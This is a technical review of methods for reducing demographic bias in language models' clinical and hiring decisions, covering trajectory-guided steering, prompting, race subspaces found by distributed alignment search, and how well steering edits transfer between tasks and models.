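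The test used discharge summaries that annotators had labelled for 16 conditions, including diabetes, asthma, gout and depression. Llama 3.1 8B received each summary twice, once followed by the line "The patient is a male" and once by the same line with "female". Each time, it answered "Yes", "No" or "Questionable" to whether the patient had a given disease. Swapping the word changed the answer for 25.1% of summaries overall, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

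#### Reading the answer at each layer

A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Sakib and colleagues use it on the last token of the prompt to compute each layer's logit difference between "Yes" and "No", which they call the margin (m below).

A positive margin favours "Yes", and the further a margin is from zero, the stronger the preference. The trajectory is the sequence of margins from layer to layer.

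The method compares two points on it, the final layer and an earlier layer that varies from note to note because the first layers give unreliable readings. To find the earlier layer, the method starts at layer 10, looks for the first sharp drop in uncertainty between "Yes" and "No", and goes back two layers. In Llama, this usually leads to about layer 14 of 32.

Sakib and colleagues found three shapes of trajectory:

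- Growing conviction: both layers favour the same answer, and the margin becomes clearly larger. Correct and incorrect answers have nearly identical trajectories, but in most of the errors the margin favours the right answer and the model writes something else.
- Static conviction: both layers favour the same answer, but the margin hardly grows. Errors are more common among trajectories of this kind.
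- Internal conflict: the two layers favour different answers. The trajectory then gives no clue to which is right.

#### The routing rule

The shape determines a correction e for each note:

```
if the two layers disagree:              e = 0
if they agree and |m_l| − |m_e| > τ:     e = m_e
if they agree and |m_l| − |m_e| ≤ τ:     e = −max(m_e, 0)

new margin = m + 2αe

m_e, m_l = margins at the earlier and final layers
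τ = growth threshold (0.5)
α = strength of the correction (0.5 for Llama)
```

The model then runs again, with αe added to the logit of "Yes" and subtracted from the logit of "No". Here are four invented cases:

| Shape | Earlier margin | Final margin | Action | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1.0 | 3.0 | Reinforce | 4.0 |
| Static, "Yes" | 1.0 | 0.8 | Oppose | −0.2 |
| Static, "No" | −1.0 | −1.2 | Leave alone | −1.2 |
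| Conflict | 1.0 | −0.5 | Leave alone | −0.5 |

Opposing a preference can change "Yes" to "No" but never "No" to "Yes". At the strength used for Llama, it changes the answer only when the preference for "Yes" has weakened between the two layers, as in the second row.

Reinforcement is harder to explain. It moves the margin further from zero, so it can't switch an answer between "Yes" and "No" if the model always writes whichever has the higher logit. Yet some answers on reinforced notes were fixed and others were broken. Sakib and colleagues do not explain why the model sometimes writes an answer other than the one with the higher logit. It may have written "Questionable", or its output may have been partly random. In either case, some of the improvement comes from making the model more likely to write the answer that already had the higher logit. If the cause is randomness, some of the swap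 inconsistency is noise too. Always taking the most likely answer would be an easy way to check.

#### Results

The method fixed 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. Because correct answers far outnumbered errors, this meant roughly 400 fixes and 200 new errors among about 17,000 answers, and overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Very few of the new errors replaced a correct "Yes", so most were probably diagnoses that the annotators had not made.

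For diabetes, the method fixed 39.3% of errors and made 0.2% of correct answers wrong. But for five of the 16 diseases, it introduced more errors than it fixed, with the worst result for venous insufficiency (poor blood flow in the leg veins).

Overall, swap inconsistency fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell more for hypertension (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%), but rose by more than three percentage points for both venous insufficiency and high triglycerides.

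The corrections concentrated on errors linked to the gender line. The method fixed 19.8% of errors where the model had answered correctly for the other gender, compared with 4.9% of errors that occurred for both. Ease of correction does not explain the difference, because when Sakib and colleagues pushed every error towards the correct answer by the same amount, they fixed 13.7% of the gender-linked errors and 14.8% of the others.

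Correcting every note, instead of leaving some alone, broke 6.4% of correct "Yes" answers, up from 0.1%. Shifting all notes by the same amount broke more answers than it fixed at every strength tested.

Sakib and colleagues compared their method with FairSteer, three prompts and contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA adds the average difference between two sets of contrasting prompts to the activations, whatever the question. CAA and FairSteer needed 30% of the notes for training, so the fair comparison is on the remaining 70%:

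| Method | Notes | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Fixes minus breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | All | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt: use documented clinical findings only | All | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt: be objective | All | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | All | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 70% | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |
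| FairSteer | 70% | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |
| CAA | 70% | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |

The advantage over FairSteer and CAA is fairly convincing, because the researchers chose those methods' best settings on the test notes. Trajectory-Guided Steering gave the same +146 when they chose its settings on the other 30%.

The comparison with prompts is weaker. None of the three prompts told the model to ignore gender. The result for step-by-step reasoning may also reflect formatting problems. Sakib and colleagues excluded notes where the original output was not one of the allowed answers, but counted such outputs as wrong after a correction. A small model that reasons at length and then fails to finish with "Final Answer: Yes" would have many answers counted as wrong even when it judged the patient correctly. They report swap inconsistency only for their own method, so a prompt may have reduced the influence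 of gender more than their method did.

The method also fixed more errors than it caused in two other small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. It requires a fixed set of answers, so it can't be used for summaries or open-ended lists of diagnoses.

#### Is gender irrelevant to all 16 diseases?

Sakib and colleagues count every changed answer as an error because they consider gender irrelevant to diagnosing any of the 16 diseases. But gout is more common in men, and depression in women.

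As in the sarcoidosis example, their premise holds if the question is what the note documents. The premise is less clearly right when the evidence is ambiguous, and the prompt allows for such cases by instructing the model to use "explicit mentions AND implicit clinical indicators". If a note describes a suddenly painful big toe but gives no diagnosis, a careful doctor would consider gout somewhat more likely in a man. However, the prompt also requires "clear evidence" for a "Yes", which limits how much prevalence should count.

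Justified use of sex differences in prevalence probably explains little of the inconsistency. Gout has a large difference but the lowest inconsistency of all 16 diseases, while hypertension, which has a much smaller difference, has the highest. For depression, a twofold difference in prevalence would shift the log-odds by about 0.7. That should change the answer only when the evidence in a note is nearly balanced, and it is unlikely that this was true of 29.6% of the notes.

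The researchers also changed only the added line, so some answers may have changed because that line contradicted words such as "Mrs." in the note.

The premise matters even more outside this test because the method cannot detect whether gender is relevant. A trajectory shows how the model's preference develops, not whether the reason for it is legitimate. On a troponin question, the method could reinforce a wrong answer that ignored the patient's sex, or reverse a correct "Yes" that depended on it. Someone would still have to restrict the method to questions where the demographic should not count. The test doesn't show what happens without that restriction, because none of the items for its 16 diseases have answers that should depend on the demographic.

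### Leaving the judgment to the model

Prompting is the main alternative to these methods. It works on commercial models and costs almost nothing, and the prompt can refer to the specific question being asked. But it relies on the model's judgment of whether the demographic is relevant, which Liu and colleagues found to be unstable.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve such judgments by prompting models first to decide whether group differences should affect the answer, and then to give the answer. They tested ten models on Wang and colleagues' four value-based benchmarks, and the two-step prompt produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

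The first step was nevertheless unreliable. The groups should differ in exactly half the questions, but Llama 3 8B answered that they should in at least 98.9% of questions on every benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, gave that answer for 97% of questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always answers that the groups should differ will be right on most of the questions where they should, which helps explain the high DiffAware scores.

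Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' judgments with the correct ones. The final answers improved on two benchmarks but hardly changed on the other two, where incorrect judgments sometimes led to equally good answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will use a clinician's label correctly just because the label is in the prompt. None of the benchmark questions were medical, so the effect would need testing on clinical cases.

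#### Equity prompts and invented details

An instruction about fairness can also lead a model to add demographics that the case never mentioned. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (August 2026), Mardian and Liu tested 47 models on 2,000 medical questions. They asked each question four ways: unchanged, with an irrelevant instruction, with a neutral clinical instruction of similar length, and with a sentence about equity. One such sentence told the model to account for disparities affecting racial and ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ patients.

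The equity sentence raised the share of responses that added an unstated demographic from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the rate rose in all 47 models. The typical model added demographics 18 times as often with the equity sentence as with the neutral one. The irrelevant instruction had no effect. Across different equity sentences, the rate ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording.

Most of the additions were harmless, since 91% were general statements about populations, which roughly matched the prompt's instructions. Only 0.71% of all responses to the equity prompts included an invented patient attribute. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in a 40-year-old woman under the other three conditions. With the equity sentence, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and incorrectly diagnosed Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

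Mardian and Liu report that the added demographics changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong option. But overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Either other answers improved under the same prompt, or the language models that judged the responses sometimes wrongly attributed errors to a demographic. Even so, the study is a clear warning against trying to remove bias by mentioning it. The result may not apply to anti-bias prompts, because they instruct the model to disregard groups, whereas an equity prompt instructs it to consider them.

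#### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Another common suggestion is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, using 286 published cases and leaving out diseases that are much more common in one sex. They made eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

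A basic prompt produced ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups. Asking the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results produced four, and chain-of-thought prompting produced none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting may reduce bias.

The study provides only weak evidence that these models were biased on the cases, or that reasoning helped. It made 288 comparisons and counted any result with p below 0.05, without correcting for the number of tests. It found 14 such results, about as many as chance alone would produce. The drop from ten to zero could also be due to chance, because the comparisons overlap (one unusually low score for Black patients affects three of them) and chance results therefore tend to come in clusters.

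Other studies of chain-of-thought prompting disagree with each other:

- In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), it reduced the effect of stigmatising language in clinical notes but did not remove it. Asking the model to rewrite the note neutrally first worked less well.
- *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that its effect on gender bias depended on the model and the dataset.
- In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), it reduced bias against a dialect in Claude Haiku but increased it in Llama 3.2.

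### Why studies disagree about prompts and internal edits

Ahsan and Wallace found that an anti-bias prompt worked less well than ablation on vignettes but better on patient notes. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, prompts failed once the setting became realistic, while the internal edit worked. Nguyen and Tan, testing a small model on invented applicants, also found that edits reduced racial bias where prompts had failed. At least four differences between the studies help explain these results.

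How well prompts work may depend on the size of the model. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models are better at reducing bias when told to, and cites earlier work in which a model with 345 million parameters did not improve. Sakib and colleagues tested prompts on a model with eight billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial models, so prompts may work better in a hospital that uses one of those. But a model that follows instructions more closely can also follow bad ones more closely. The leading commercial models in Mardian and Liu's study added demographics in 49% of responses to equity prompts, compared with 37% for small open models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, more capable models were better at avoiding unjustified distinctions but no better at recognising justified ones.

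Which method scores higher can depend on the task, even with the same model. Li and colleagues compared FairSteer with a method that identifies patterns of bias and then adds a warning to the prompt. With Llama-3 8B, FairSteer scored 90.2% on BBQ and the warning method scored 55.5%, but on UnQover the warning method scored 99.8% and FairSteer scored 58.0%. UnQover's questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so a prompt that makes a model cautious can score almost perfectly. BBQ also includes questions that the text does answer, and the same caution lowers the score on those. A medical test containing only invariance items would similarly favour an overcautious prompt.

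Prompt wording matters too, and researchers often put less effort into it than into tuning an edit. Sakib and colleagues tried many settings for each steering method but only one version of each prompt. In Benkirane and colleagues' tests on clinical cases, adding an anti-bias instruction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning as well brought accuracy to 1.7 points above the original level for men and 0.5 points below it for women. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), no prompting strategy worked consistently across models.

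Finally, the studies measure different things. Karvonen and Marks measured the gap between groups, Sakib and colleagues counted fixed and broken answers, and Horiuchi and colleagues counted significant differences. A prompt that made the model equally inaccurate for everyone would succeed on the first measure and fail on the second. A fair comparison would test prompts and edits on the same model, with the same tuning effort, and score both on invariance and dependence items.

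## Whether an edit made for one task works on another

Researchers usually tune an edit on one task and report how well it works on that task. A hospital would want to reuse the edit, because one model may serve many tools, each with its own prompts, and vendors update models often. Before reusing it, someone has to check that it still works with the new prompts or model version.

### Four kinds of transfer

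| What changes | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical task | From depression risk to pain relief | Score the same edit on the new task's invariance and dependence items |
| Prompt wording | From free text to a bulleted list | Keep the patients and the question, and change one feature of the prompt at a time |
| Demographic cue | From "Black" to a name or country of origin | Keep the case and change only the cue |
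| Model | From one version to the next | Compare the old edit with one fitted to the new model |

To test whether an edit transfers to another task, its direction, layer and strength have to stay the same. Retuning them can show that the method works on the new task, but not that the original edit does. For example, Ahsan and colleagues retuned their patch when they moved from vignettes to hospital notes, so they did not test transfer.

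One way to score transfer is to compare the old edit with a new one fitted to the new setting:

```
transfer share = (gap before − gap after old edit)
               / (gap before − gap after new edit)
```

A share of 1 means the old edit works as well as the new one, 0 means it does nothing, and a negative share means it makes the gap worse. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a scale like this for transfer between models.

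A high share can still be misleading. In *CogBias* (2026), directions learned for one family of cognitive biases also reduced the others, but so did any large enough change to the activations. Researchers therefore need to test both random directions of the same size and directions for unrelated concepts. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the intended vector had an effect of 0.54 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.18 for a random vector, but three other comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

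### Nguyen and Tan's race subspace

The most direct test of whether a demographic edit transfers between tasks used university admissions and hiring. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave profiles of invented applicants to two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Admissions profiles listed grades, clubs and recommendation letters, and hiring profiles listed experience, education and referrals. The only clue to race was a first name, taken from lists of 100 names each for Asian, Black, Latino and white applicants. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No".

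Nguyen and Tan compared each profile's decisions across the four groups, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0:

```
bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of a profile's four decisions
```

A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions, so the decision depended on the name for 27% to 31% of profiles.

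To find where the models represent race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS resembles activation patching, but it learns which part of the activation to copy. That part is a subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations. The search works as follows:

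1. Choose two profiles, a target and a source. In one example, the target is Scott, with a grade average of 3.46, and the source is Deandre, with 1.61.
2. Change only the name in the target's prompt, so that Deandre has Scott's grades, and record the model's answer. The patch should reproduce this answer.
3. Run the two original prompts and save their activations, h_t for the target and h_s for the source, at one token and layer.
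4. Replace the part of h_t that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of h_s:

```
h′ = h_t − P·h_t + P·h_s

P = projection onto the subspace
```

5. Let the model finish, compare its answer with the one from step 2, and adjust the subspace to make a match more likely.
6. Repeat for about 2,000 pairs, then test the subspace on new pairs.

Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives the answer from step 2. Guessing would score about 50% because the pairs were balanced. Accuracy was highest at the last token of the prompt, where it reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring in Gemma, and 74% in LLaMA.

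Nguyen and Tan then reduced the bias by race averaging, which replaces each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants from all four groups. A hospital processing one patient at a time would have to store an average in advance. Race averaging cut Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring, and raised acceptance rates by 5 and 2 percentage points, respectively. Deleting the subspace cut the admissions bias score by 81% but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

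Race averaging worked less well on LLaMA. It cut the bias score by 33% for admissions but left white applicants ahead of Asian applicants, the reverse of the original bias. For hiring, race averaging raised the score from 26.8 to 37.8.

### What happened on new tasks and prompts

Nguyen and Tan next used each of Gemma's subspaces in a setting it had not been trained on. Their two controls were deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace and averaging the entire activation. The table shows whichever control gave the lower bias score.

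| Subspace learned on | Used on | Bias score before | After race averaging | Best control | Change in acceptance after race averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 points |
| Free text | Bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 points |
| Names only | Race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | +21 points |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.9 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 0 points |
| Bulleted list | Free text | 10.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 | +2 points |
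| Race stated | Names only | 12.0 | 4.4 | 17.4 | +12 points |

Editing the race subspace found on the admissions task cut hiring bias by 63%, more than editing the hiring task's own subspace did at a different layer. This is the study's best evidence of transfer, but deleting random dimensions also cut the bias by 46%. The acceptance rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 profiles per group. If so, editing the race subspace outperformed deleting random dimensions by only about a dozen profiles. A closer control would have averaged the applicants' values within a random subspace instead of deleting them.

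When the prompt was formatted as a bulleted list, the bias score fell because Gemma rejected almost all applicants, with its acceptance rate dropping from 41% to 4%. Nguyen and Tan attribute the failure to a seemingly harmless change of format, but the new prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1% and omitted the instruction to be "very selective". Their test can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the layout.

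Stating the applicant's race in the prompt reversed Gemma's bias before any edit. Gemma had favoured white applicants when only names indicated race, but when the prompt stated race, it accepted 19% of white applicants and 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups. Race averaging raised the white acceptance rate to 69% and removed most of the gap. Nguyen and Tan still count this as a failure because averaging the whole activation worked about as well, so the race subspace added little.

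Transfer in the opposite direction, from stated race to names, clearly beat both controls. Hu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when models had to guess a patient's race from indirect clues in clinical sentences. Suppressing neurons found from explicit mentions of race corrected more wrong guesses than suppressing neurons found from indirect mentions. But the task was to name a race, and the neurons found from explicit mentions may influence that most directly. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

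In LLaMA, the subspace from the admissions task lowered the bias score for hiring from 27.7 to zero, but only because the model hired everyone. When race was stated, the score fell only from 12.6 to 10.8. The acceptance rates printed for that test are identical to those from an earlier experiment, so the result may contain a copying error.

### What a 500-dimensional race subspace may contain

Gemma 2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so a 500-dimensional subspace covers almost a quarter of the space. The averages for four racial groups can differ along at most three directions, and the averages for 400 names along at most 399, so the subspace is large enough to distinguish every name in the study.

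The training does not limit those dimensions to race. DAS looks for a subspace that produces the right answer, and the last token's activation may also contain the applicant's grades and the model's emerging decision. In the original DAS work, for example, a subspace that seemed to represent a logical relation between two words turned out to consist partly of information about which words they were.

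*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. Nguyen and Tan built on it but fixed the size at 500 dimensions for Gemma and 1,000 for LLaMA, because those sizes reduced bias best. That choice suits their goal, but it does not identify the smallest subspace that represents race.

The training objective can also exaggerate how much a subspace matters. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. If the whole shifts the logit difference by 1 and a learned part shifts it by 3, the rest must shift it by about −2. They observed an excess of about this size in a small Qwen model that judged film reviews. Training DAS to match the natural effect, instead of making the desired answer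 as likely as possible, removed most of the excess. Nguyen and Tan used an objective that rewards larger effects, so their subspace may include directions that push strongly towards "Yes" or "No" regardless of the applicant's race.

In a clinical model, a subspace this large could also hold information about blood pressure, smoking or pregnancy, and averaging would blur it. A researcher could check by trying to predict those facts from the values inside the subspace, and by testing whether a much smaller subspace reduces bias equally well.

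A single direction can also mix concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2026) split a vector for unsafe answers into components and found that some were related to refusing requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour. They also cite an earlier case in which steering a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse.

### Steering vectors on new tasks

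Results for other kinds of steering are also mixed. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that vectors often worked on new prompts but, for several concepts, failed after a reasonable change of wording.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, July 2026) tested 36 style traits, such as a formal tone or rhyme, in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. It derived a steering vector for each trait from answers to everyday questions, such as how to make good coffee, and then applied the vector while the model summarised documents or wrote emails. Many traits became weaker on these tasks, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger.

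Some of these changes may come from differences in scoring. GPT-4.1-mini rated the everyday answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues also found that using two vectors together weakened the traits by 16 to 40 points out of 100, even on the original task. A hospital that wants to edit both sex and race should therefore test the two edits together.

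Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models questions with a misleading hint, then steered them to acknowledge the hint in their reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector made with one hint or set of questions worked about as well on others. In Gemma-3 4B, steering had almost no effect, even in the setting where the vector was made. They distinguish efficacy, whether steering works in a given setting, from transfer, whether a vector made elsewhere works there too. This distinction helps explain the LLaMA results, because the model's own hiring subspace had already failed to reduce hiring bias.

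Two studies are closer to demographic bias. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), race vectors significantly reduced the effect of race on the output in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset. At high strength, one vector made from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, increased that effect on COMPAS itself. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that vectors for a user's expertise affected both question answering and hiring. A representation can therefore influence more than one task, so an edit may transfer to other tasks but may also have unintended effects.

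Vectors with similar directions can have effects of different strengths. Cyberey and colleagues made two gender vectors from different datasets and used both to measure gender bias in credit scoring. In Ministral-8B, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means an identical direction, but the measured bias was −2.4 points with one and −0.9 with the other.

Moving an edit to another model is harder because each model has its own activation space. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) learned a mapping between two models' activation spaces and used it to translate steering vectors. The translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on average than vectors made in the receiving model. Versions of the same model are more alike, and in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors for mathematical reasoning usually kept some of their benefit when moved between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions.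 Sakib and colleagues' method, which needs no learned direction, had a net benefit in three models.

### Why the results conflict

In résumé screening, Karvonen and Marks found that edits made with synthetic text also worked well on real résumés, and that edits made with names also worked well on college affiliations. They used synthetic text partly to test the problem Nguyen and Tan had reported. In clinical work, edits had strong effects on vignettes, but Ahsan and Wallace found weak effects on real notes. No experiment has isolated the cause of these differences, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

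Whether an edit transfers to another task may depend on how much of the model it covers. Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer, so later layers could still read the applicant's name from earlier tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. The choice of layer can also matter. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the difference between racial groups kept growing through the layers of Gemma 3 12B, but steering had an effect only at the middle layers. The race vectors that transferred between datasets came from a single layer, so one layer may be enough if it is the right one, but an edit at every layer depends less on that choice.

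Nguyen and Tan used models with two and three billion parameters, while Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion. Shan and Mueller found that race features were more diffuse in Gemma-2 2B than in the 9B version, and that editing them worked less well in the smaller model. They found that gender edits were less affected. Model size cannot explain the gap between vignettes and notes, because Ahsan and Wallace found that gap within the same models.

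How an edit was learned may affect whether it works on another task. DAS chooses a subspace by its effect on the answers to one task, so it may pick up features specific to that task's prompts. Karvonen and Marks took the difference between two groups' average activations, without reference to any decision, which could explain why their directions transferred better. Evidence from other steering work is less supportive, since Nguyen, Cox and colleagues got similar results from vectors optimised for an output and vectors made from average differences.

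Researchers could change the names on Karvonen and Marks's résumés without changing the qualifications. In hospital notes, race and sex are linked to clinical facts, so an edit may disturb those facts or miss the clues they give about a patient's race or sex. This could plausibly explain the weak results on notes, but it can't explain the failures Nguyen and Tan found, because they assigned qualifications at random.

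The two hiring studies seem most likely to conflict because their edits differed in how many layers they changed and how they were learned. The difficulty with clinical notes seems most likely to come from links between demographics and disease. Running both edits on the same models and prompts, once at a single layer and once at every layer, would test the first two explanations. Testing the better edit on clinical cases with and without such links would test the third.

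### What to check before reusing an edit

A quick preliminary check is to record the activation difference for each pair of cases in the new setting and see whether the differences point in similar directions. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is more reliable when the differences align more closely. If they point in many directions, a single vector is unlikely to work well.

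The full test should use the unchanged edit, with acceptable limits set before anyone sees the results:

1. **Tasks.** Use at least three tasks that played no part in tuning. For an edit made on depression risk, these could be pain relief, checking a record for a documented diagnosis and, for dependence items, reading troponin results.
2. **Wordings.** Try free text, a list and the hospital's own templates, and vary the order of the answer options. Keep the clinical facts and decision rule the same.
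3. **Cues.** Indicate the demographic by a label, by pronouns, by several names per group and by indirect details such as language. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows why one type of cue is not enough.
4. **Hospitals.** Use notes and known outcomes from at least two hospitals that supplied no data for the edit.
5. **Model versions.** Repeat the test after every update, including further training on local notes. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built an edit for shorter answers into five models' weights and found that it kept 73% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, but largely disappeared in two of them.

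Each test should also include the unedited model, an anti-bias prompt, an edit fitted to the new setting, and random and unrelated directions of the same size. Any of these results should stop the edit's use in the setting where it occurs:

- The edit breaks more dependence items than the limit allows.
- The group gap shrinks because the model gives nearly everyone the same answer, as Gemma did with the bulleted list.
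- A random or unrelated direction reduces the gap about as well. The edit then has no demonstrated connection to the demographic.
- The gap reverses or widens under an ordinary change of wording or cue.
- Predictions become less accurate or less well calibrated for any group at a new hospital.
- The internal signal weakens but the answers become less fair. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), steering reduced a measure of gender information inside two Qwen models by a factor of three to eight, while the disparity in their recommendations grew.
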